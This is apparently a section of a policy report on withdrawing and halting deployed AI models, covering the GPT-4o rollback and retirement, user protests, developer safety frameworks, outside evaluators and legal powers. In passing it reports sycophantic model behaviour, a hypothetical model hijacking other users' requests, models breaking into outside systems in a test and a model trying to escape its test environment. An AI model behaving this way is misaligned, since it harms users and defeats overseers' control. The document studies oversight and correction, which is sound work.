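A provider can do many things short of switching a model off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorts the options into five groups. It draws on the way companies respond to cyberattacks.

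| Correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limit who uses the model | Block certain users, or admit only those on an approved list |
| Limit how much they use it | Cap requests per hour, or the number of users or applications |
| Limit what the model can do | Filter its answers, shorten its memory of a conversation, stop customers from fine-tuning it |
| Limit what people use it for | Forbid high-stakes uses, cut the model off from the web and other tools |
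| Shut it down | Take it off the market, cut the power, delete it, or bar its return until outsiders have reviewed it |

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work of correcting a deployed model into four stages. In preparation, the developer decides which dangers to look for, what evidence triggers a correction, who may order it and what customers will use instead. In monitoring, the developer gathers that evidence. In execution, it contains the damage, alerts the authorities and moves critical customers to a substitute. In recovery, it repairs and retests the model, then restores or abandons it. They illustrate why preparation comes first with a hypothetical case in which a model starts hijacking other users' requests at night. The security team shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep, because the response plan lets them.

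This early framework was meant for catastrophes and suits slow harms less well. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that some social effects may never be recognized as incidents, and they are unsure whether corrections would work against them.

Developers have since adopted parts of the toolkit. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch an emotional conversation to a model the user had not chosen (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). The company also estimates users' ages to treat minors differently. Other developers have capped hours of use or removed one of several ways to access a model. The main purpose of the preparation stage is to commit a developer in advance to act on a set amount of evidence, and none of these steps did that.

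### Undoing an update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

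OpenAI had already tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the automatic tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It thinks the flattery arose partly because training had begun to reward answers that users gave a thumbs-up. Users' approval was therefore a poor test for this fault, and a larger trial that measured the same thing would probably have missed it too. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns like the testers' block a launch even when the numbers look good.

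The GPT-4o update was easy to roll back because it was only days old and users already knew the version that replaced it. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about two earlier chatbots, Tay, which Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours, and Galactica, which Meta withdrew after three days. Few other products relied on them by then. But a rollback removes only what the update added. The restored version of GPT-4o was still sycophantic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

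### Retiring GPT-4o

Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. It had been the default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI relented within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In October Sam Altman promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults, but three months later OpenAI announced that it would retire the model.

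| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restores it for paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | Access ends for most ChatGPT users |
| 17 February 2026 | The API version that matched ChatGPT's ends |
| 3 April 2026 | Business and education customers lose it in their custom chatbots |
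| 23 October 2026 | Planned end of the first dated API version |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned end of the last two dated API versions |

The last of these shutdowns will come 17 months after the first attempt. OpenAI could surely have moved faster in an emergency. OpenAI (2026) gave reasons that were not urgent: newer models had improved, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Harm also seems to have played a part. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI officials had struggled to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer alternatives. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or had breakdowns, including at least one who had killed someone else. A victims' group had collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving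 GPT-4o. These lawsuits and cases don't show how often the model caused harm. But if OpenAI did want to remove it for safety, the six months between its two removals from ChatGPT were action lag, much of it caused by protest.

The 0.1% figure understates the remaining dependence on GPT-4o. Free users could no longer choose the model, which kept the share low, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Those who stay with an old model to the end are also likely to be the most attached to it. Waiting for use to decline therefore reduces the number of people a withdrawal affects, but not how badly it affects those who remain.

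### What the protesters wanted

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 2% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about switching to something else.

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) read 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% dependence on it for work. Lai argues that being denied a choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights, but the posts show only a correlation between the two, and they came from just 381 accounts. We can't tell from either study how the typical user felt, or whether people were better or worse off months after losing the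 model.

The campaign continued after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported that supporters were still posting daily in October 2026 (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026).

### Two withdrawals by other developers

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November. Until then they would have a daily limit, which would start at two hours and shrink as the date approached, according to Fortune (2025). Families had filed a growing number of lawsuits against the company over the previous year.

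Character.AI tapered access because a sudden end could be dangerous. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some children might harm themselves when they lost their chatbots, and asked the state to issue a public warning. The company said it had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety and given users lists of other forums and mental health services.

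A much smaller company withdrew its product completely. Joe Braidwood and the clinical psychologist Richard Stott closed Yara AI, a therapy chatbot, in November 2025, about a year after its launch, because they concluded that it could not be made safe enough. Fortune (2025) reported that the product was free and that they cancelled a subscription service they had been about to launch, so they gave up future income but lost no paying subscribers.

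### Why withdrawal gets harder with time

Businesses adapt their software to a particular model. They learn which instructions work, connect the model to their own systems and test the results. They have to redo much of this work for a replacement. Some pay to fine-tune the model on their own data, and OpenAI shuts down these customised versions together with the original. A replacement that scores higher on general tests may still break a product that relied on the old model's quirks.

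People may also lose the skills they would need if a model were withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues include human operators among the possible substitutes for a withdrawn model. In the earlier example of 10,000 family doctors, three years of using a model reduced the share of cases they could recognise without it from 90% to 87%. If the provider then withdrew the model for a year, the doctors would miss 13,000 of 100,000 cases, compared with 7,300 while they had it. They would have missed 10,000 if they had kept their skills.

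Users who are emotionally attached to a system may resist its withdrawal, and the withdrawal may harm them. Lai describes how users of the companion app Replika experienced the removal of erotic role-play in 2023 as the death of their companion. When another service, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead people to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety problem in itself. Some people also believe a model keeps them alive. One GPT-4o user told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide. A developer that discovers dependence late may therefore hurt some people by keeping the model and others by removing it.

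Revenue also makes withdrawal harder. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o helped bring large increases in ChatGPT's daily users. OpenAI says it restored the model in August 2025 after feedback from paying subscribers. Competition makes the loss of revenue greater, since a customer whose product stops working may move to a rival and not come back. O'Brien and colleagues worry that careful companies will lose business this way to careless ones. A developer that holds a model back before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*), avoids this risk because no customers depend on the model yet.

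Dependence can make a harmful model worth keeping. Suppose a model does each user $30 a year more harm than good, and its developer must choose between withdrawing it now and replacing it in a year. If the choice comes in the first week, when giving up the model costs a user $5, withdrawing it gains $25 per user. If the choice comes after two years of use, when giving it up costs $50, withdrawing it loses $20 per user, even though the model would still not be worth releasing.

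People who have not started using the model have nothing to give up, so refusing a new customer is worth the full $30, as long as that person does not turn to something equally harmful. Cloud providers already do this for commercial reasons. Microsoft, for example, first closes an old model to new customers and lets existing ones continue until a later retirement date. A developer that suspected a slow harm could close a model to new customers on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw it completely.

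### Models that anyone can download

A developer cannot recall open weights because downloaded copies run without any connection to the developer. On 31 October 2025, Google removed its open model Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers to try models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn said Gemma had invented news stories about her. Google said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had never intended. VentureBeat reported that the model remained available through Google's API. Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. Whatever the exact number, the removal did not affect their copies.

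Cloud companies still have some control, because most large-scale AI services run in their data centres. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could check who rents large amounts of computing power, help trace a harmful service to its operator and shut the service down. This would work for a companion app with a million users, whether or not its model was open, but not for small models that people run on their own devices, such as the smallest Gemma, which can run on a phone.

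Developers can also prepare for what people can do with an open model. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, people use a leaked model to write prompts that get past the safeguards of a stronger hosted one. The hosted model's developer takes it offline, uses a copy of the leaked model to train better defences, and then restores service. This helps against misuse, but it doesn't help someone who has come to depend on a downloaded companion.

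Some of GPT-4o's supporters want OpenAI to publish the weights of retired models. 量子位 describes a proposal of 7 October 2026 for OpenAI to release the finished model under a suitable licence, without the training data or methods. OpenAI would no longer have to pay to run the model, and users would not have to fear losing it again. But nobody could then withdraw it, and OpenAI reportedly found it hard to make safe.

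Keeping old models available would let researchers study slow harms by following people who used the same model for five years, which providers' retirement schedules now rule out. A developer could allow this without publishing the weights, by keeping a retired model running for consenting participants in a supervised study.

### What happens when users switch to something else

Withdrawing a model reduces harm only to the extent that what its users do next is safer. Suppose 10 million people use a companion chatbot that would eventually make 8% of them dependent. The provider withdraws it before that happens, and 2 million users give up chatbots while the other 8 million move to substitutes.

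| Share of their users whom the substitutes make dependent | Dependent users after withdrawal | Change from 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 800,000 fewer |
| 4% | 320,000 | 480,000 fewer |
| 8% | 640,000 | 160,000 fewer |
| 12% | 960,000 | 160,000 more |

If people switch to equally harmful substitutes, withdrawing a system helps only those who stop altogether, and if the substitutes are worse, withdrawal can backfire. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. These versions may lack the official one's safeguards.

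OpenAI had an advantage because it could offer users a substitute. It automatically moved old conversations to newer models, and Wu notes that OpenAI had described GPT-5 as producing less unhealthy emotional reliance than GPT-4o. If that is right, users who stayed with ChatGPT moved to a safer model. Character.AI could not steer its young users this way once they left. Child safety advocates praised its age limit, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about whether the company could verify ages and about harms from chatbots more broadly.

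Withdrawing a single model does almost nothing about lost skills, because the losses add up across models. Google made a related argument about Gemma when it told Blackburn that invented facts are inherent to all language models. Blackburn rejected this as an excuse, but if Google was right, removing Gemma from one website did little to reduce invented facts overall.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers tell each other about dangers their models may share. In their case of the model that hijacked requests, the developer refuses to bring back its older models until it has tested them for the same fault, and it urges rivals to restrict models of similar size. This would leave users with fewer substitutes, but it requires competitors to accept losses because of a fault found in somebody else's product.

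### Keeping withdrawal possible

Notice gives people time to prepare for a model's retirement. In July 2025 Microsoft promised at least 60 days. OpenAI promises API customers at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action, but preview versions may get only two weeks. OpenAI does not always give the full six months. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for the last two dated versions of GPT-4o, though its *Deprecations* page had listed the six-month rule in August. OpenAI's retirement schedule gives no reason for the shorter notice. People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 15 days, so those most likely to be emotionally attached to it had much less time than software developers.

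Giving users notice before withdrawing a system prolongs their exposure to harm. If a harm builds up evenly over five years of use, another six months adds a tenth to each user's total. This may be acceptable for a slow harm if the developer stops admitting new users on the day it gives notice. Six months would be far too long for a model that helps people make weapons, which is why the exception for safety matters.

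Contracts can make withdrawal less costly for the developer. O'Brien and colleagues recommend clauses that let the developer restrict a model in an emergency, and exceptions to any guarantee that the service will stay available. Without these terms, a company afraid of breaking its contracts might restore a dangerous model too soon. Customers would bear more of the risk and would probably want lower prices or compensation, such as refunds or credit. Developers could share these costs through a mutual insurance fund like those of shipowners. The fund would need strict rules, or careful companies would end up paying for the mistakes of careless ones.

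A fallback can be an older model, ordinary software or a person. OpenAI lets some business and university customers turn older models back on for a limited time (OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). Keeping an older model running alongside the new one costs money, and the older model may have the same fault. For the most dangerous uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues think it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

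People need practice to take over when a system is withdrawn. Suppose the 10,000 doctors handled one case in ten without the model instead of one in 20, and that this was enough to keep their unaided success rate at 90%. They would miss about 150 more diagnoses over the first three years, because the model is more accurate than they are. If the provider then withdrew the model for a year, they would miss 3,000 fewer than they would have without the extra practice. The practice would therefore be worthwhile if the chance of such a withdrawal was above 5%. Practising on recorded cases would avoid the extra missed diagnoses, but would take up doctors' time.

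Gradual withdrawal is gentler on attached users and could also produce evidence. If a provider ended users' access in random order over several months, researchers could compare people who had lost the chatbot with similar people who still had it. They would learn whether the distress passed and whether loneliness fell afterwards. The people who lost access last would be exposed for longer, so this approach suits only harms that build up slowly.

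Rehearsals would show whether these preparations work. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers train their staff on the response plan, and customers could take part by switching to their fallbacks for an hour or a day. A rehearsal can reveal software that fails without the model, or staff who no longer know the manual procedure. Doctors would miss more diagnoses if they rehearsed with patients, just as in an outage, so a clinic would do better to use recorded cases.

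## How a developer can halt its own deployment

Fallbacks and notice periods help only if someone decides to withdraw the model. Someone at the company has to notice a problem, judge whether it crosses a threshold and take it to a person with the authority to stop the release. Others may be able to overrule that person, and the company may have to tell outsiders.

Companies can make the chain from detection to pause very short for sudden dangers. After several of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test in 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot resolve the alert in that window, the monitoring triggers an automatic pause, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic built a similar tool that blocks a model's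 attempts to escape its test environment. No comparable trigger exists for gradual harms, such as a million people becoming slightly lonelier, so people have to decide whether to halt deployment. Companies set out what they have promised to do in their safety frameworks.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company's experts assess the risks of its models every three to six months and draft a report, which other staff criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to release. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect most of the board.

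Anthropic's board and the Trust have to approve the report themselves only if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the danger anyway. Anthropic publishes a redacted version and shows the full report to at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

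Anthropic commits itself to delay only for models that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and only in some circumstances.

| Situation once Anthropic has such a model, or soon will | What it has committed to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
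| Strong evidence that every competitor with one has good safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

In the last case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". Yet halting is hardest, and a commitment to halt is most needed, in a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic will also seldom have a clear lead, since Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

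### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two main thresholds. Models reach "High" if they significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy them "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". Models reach "Critical" if they create a new kind of threat, and these need safeguards even during development. A Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

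This chain worked quickly in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its upcoming model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days.

The promise is loose because OpenAI decides which safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that it "isn't much of a commitment", since it generally doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI had earlier promised not to release anything above medium risk, but Fortune (2025) reports that it said in 2025 it might release a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one.

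Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". It releases a model that has reached one only after an internal governance body accepts the case that the model is safe enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that nine of 12 companies' frameworks, including the three discussed here, have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. METR reviewed Anthropic's previous policy, so its entry for Anthropic now overstates the company's commitment.

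### Why a slow harm would probably not trigger a halt

The threats that METR finds most often in developers' frameworks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. These can do enormous damage soon after someone misuses a model or loses control of it. Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks also cover discrimination, which can build up gradually, but METR lists neither company among those with conditions for halting deployment.

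OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk exclude most slow harms. It tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A gradual loss of writing skill would not qualify unless it became that severe and impossible to repair.

In 2025 OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. Fortune reported that the company would instead restrict political uses through its terms of service and monitor for violations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but did not think this excused OpenAI. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that month to explain how the company meets Californian and EU requirements, covers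 harmful manipulation, probably because the EU's code of practice names that risk.

| Company | Closest it comes to slow harm | Could slow harm to users trigger a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No threshold covers it, though executives could choose to pause |
| OpenAI | Harmful manipulation | Only in extreme cases |
| Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation | Only if the manipulation threatens severe harm |

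Manipulation is an odd risk to set a threshold for if companies want to catch slow harms, because eight weeks of hidden persuasion hardly changed opinions in an experiment by Velez and colleagues. None of the three companies has a threshold for dependence or lost skills. Anthropic leaves risks short of catastrophe to its usage policy and societal impacts research, which are not part of this chain of decisions.

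*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should not set thresholds alone and recommends limits for eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Covering more risks would help, but developers check most thresholds by testing what a model can do, while slow harms show up in the people who use it. A threshold for slow harm therefore has to be based on what happens to people after release.

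A developer can commit in advance to a rule for halting its deployment. For example, it could give 5,000 randomly chosen applicants access to a chatbot, keep another 5,000 waiting, and test everyone's unaided writing each year. It would promise to admit no new users if those with access scored, on average, more than 0.05 standard deviations below those without. If the chatbot were harmless, about one review in 160 would trigger a halt by chance. If it lowered scores by 0.1 standard deviations, each review would have a more than 99% chance of triggering a halt, provided that nobody dropped out.

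The developer would also have to decide what happens if nobody acts on the result. The number of users can keep growing if a halt requires an order from the chief executive, but growth stops if permission to add users expires every year and the board doesn't renew it.

### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Until this year, Anthropic had a stronger commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place. The new policy of 24 February separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot follow the industry recommendations alone.

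Anthropic's reason is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. GovAI saw some value in a company's honesty about its constraints but worried that other companies would weaken their own policies.

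The argument is weaker for slow harms, as it is when countries worry about rivals. If Anthropic closed a chatbot that made people dependent on it, users who did not switch to another would be better off whatever its rivals did.

Some later changes gave outsiders more influence. Since April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers may publish criticism of Anthropic's conduct as long as they keep confidential information secret. But in July, Anthropic dropped its promise to show the full report to all regular-clearance staff and introduced the minimum of 200.

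Anthropic also voluntarily paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 30 November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. These halts show that companies will sometimes accept delay without a binding rule. But they all concerned loss of control, security or misuse, and none took an existing model away from its users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable pacing that others can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

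### A threshold met in November

Anthropic's experience shows the limits of a threshold. Its policy calls for extra measures if AI progress reaches double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97.

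In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

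Meeting the threshold did not trigger an automatic halt. It calls for closer logging of AI development, ambitious security research and outside review, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Anthropic had also warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards, and later added that this had already happened. It knows far less about its users' lives than about its own research, which it records in detail, so it would probably be even slower to recognise a gradual harm to users.

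### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can make evidence harder for executives to ignore. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

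Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR analysed Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could have helped other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

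METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, which gives it some independence, although AI companies provide it with access and free use of their models. It still needs a company's invitation, and it can warn the public but not order a halt. Its work at Anthropic was about how fast AI is improving AI. To find slow harms, a company would have to give similar access to psychologists or education researchers and let them follow users for years.

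### Who controls Anthropic

Executives who want to halt a product also need owners who will let them. Under the share structure in Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing, ordinary investors have little power to object. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, and the Trust elects a majority of the board. The founders lose their voting control if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share.

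Shareholders therefore could not easily force Anthropic to release a model or put one back on sale. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but also gives a few people a lot of authority. Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive who makes release decisions, so the Trust is the main check on him.

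The Trust may be a weak check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If the founders wanted to keep a harmful product deployed, the trustees could try to appoint directors who disagreed, but they might not win.

### Whether a company would withdraw a profitable product

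Even well-meaning executives have a strong reason not to act on uncertain evidence. Suppose a chatbot earns its developer $1 billion a year and gives its users another $200 million in benefits. Early studies suggest a 30% chance that it does $5 billion of damage a year. The expected damage is $1.5 billion a year, so society would be better off without it. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost is $150 million, and it can expect to gain $850 million a year by keeping the chatbot running.

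According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its filing that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A company that believes this will find it hard to halt a deployment when the revenue pays for its research.

Amodei argues for a "Race to the Top", in which a reputation for responsibility helps companies attract better staff and other companies copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He admits that commercial pressure in the other direction is very real.

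Investors have not always punished developers for restraint. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% after it postponed its next model. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and Anthropic was delaying a future product rather than giving up sales of a current one. Reputation also gives a developer the most reason to halt when the public can see the danger. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the loudest public pressure was to bring it back.

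Liability could help by making the company pay for more of the damage, but delay weakens its effect even if victims can prove their case. Suppose the chatbot's developer expected to pay for all the damage ten years later. If it values money 10% less for each year that payment is delayed, an expected bill of $1.5 billion is equivalent to paying only about $520 million today. That is less than the year's profit, so it would keep selling. Insurance premiums or a deposit paid in advance would make the developer pay some of the cost earlier.

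### Coordination and antitrust

Companies could also agree to halt together, so that none of them loses customers to the others. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed their letter. If each company were willing to pause as long as the others did, they could all pause safely, but without trust in each other they would all carry on. Evaluators who work inside several companies, as METR now does, could help build that trust. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on "strong evidence" about rivals' safeguards, which these evaluators could also provide if the rivals let them share it.

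An agreement between competing developers to hold back their products might be illegal. Each company may decide to do so on its own, but US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Concern for safety is not a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could refuse to compete on price because low bids might endanger the public.

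In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

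The legal risk depends on what companies agree to do. Companies that tell competitors about a dangerous fault, or choose a common test for emotional dependence, remain free to sell what they like. An agreement to withdraw companion chatbots from teenagers on the same day is riskier because it removes that freedom. Slow harms such as lost skills may require a joint withdrawal, because one company's withdrawal achieves little. But the evidence is likely to be uncertain, which would make the agreement harder to defend in court. Companies would face less legal risk if a government ordered the halt, since they would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with each other.

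## What powers governments have to halt a deployed model

Officials need legal authority, and usually some evidence of danger, to order companies to halt a model. The usual test in product-safety law is whether a risk is unreasonable.

### Unreasonable risk

The US Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 lets a federal commission ban a product that poses an unreasonable risk of injury if no safety standard would adequately protect the public. Courts treat unreasonable risk as a balancing test. In *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. CPSC* (1978), a case about swimming-pool slides, a federal appeals court weighed the severity and likelihood of injury against the harm that regulation would do to manufacturers and consumers. EU product law has a similar test, based on whether a danger exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable in foreseeable use, including how long people use the product.

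A balancing test, which weighs expected damage against benefits, can justify a halt before anyone has proved harm. The chatbot in the previous section's example brought its developer and users $1.2 billion a year and had a 30% chance of doing $5 billion of damage a year. A regulator that had to show the chatbot was more likely than not to be harmful could not halt it, but under a balancing test it could do so at any probability above 24%, the point at which expected damage equals the $1.2 billion benefit.

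Slow harm can count as an unreasonable risk, but courts have been strict about the evidence. In 1982 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned a foam insulation that released formaldehyde, partly because the gas had caused cancer in rats. A federal appeals court struck down the ban the next year, finding the evidence too weak.

Asbestos, whose cancers usually take decades to appear, shows how long a ban can take even when the evidence of harm is much stronger than it is for chatbots. By 1989 scientists knew that asbestos caused cancer, and that year the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products under a chemicals law that also used the phrase "unreasonable risk". A court overturned most of the ban in 1991, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. Congress changed the law in 2016 so that the agency would judge the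 risk without weighing costs, and in 2024 the EPA banned the last kind of asbestos still imported.

### The standard in AI bills

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered frontier AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training began, developers would also have had to be able to shut down the model and every version they controlled. This requirement would not have covered copies of open weights on other people's computers.

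Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. The state's later law, SB 53, requires disclosure and incident reports but does not bar dangerous releases.

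The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 went further, barring large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But she signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended version of 27 March 2026 removed the prohibition, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The prohibition never applied, because the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

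The amendments also removed a yearly independent audit and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The one remaining condition on deployment is that a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to operate a frontier model in New York. Under this law, the state can therefore object to a deployment if the developer hasn't met these requirements, but not because the model is unreasonably dangerous.

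Neither state's threshold would have done much about slow harm. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original New York law defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Cooley adds that the harm had to come from certain kinds of conduct, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction or acting autonomously, so ordinary conversation would not have qualified.

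### How the United States took Fable 5 offline

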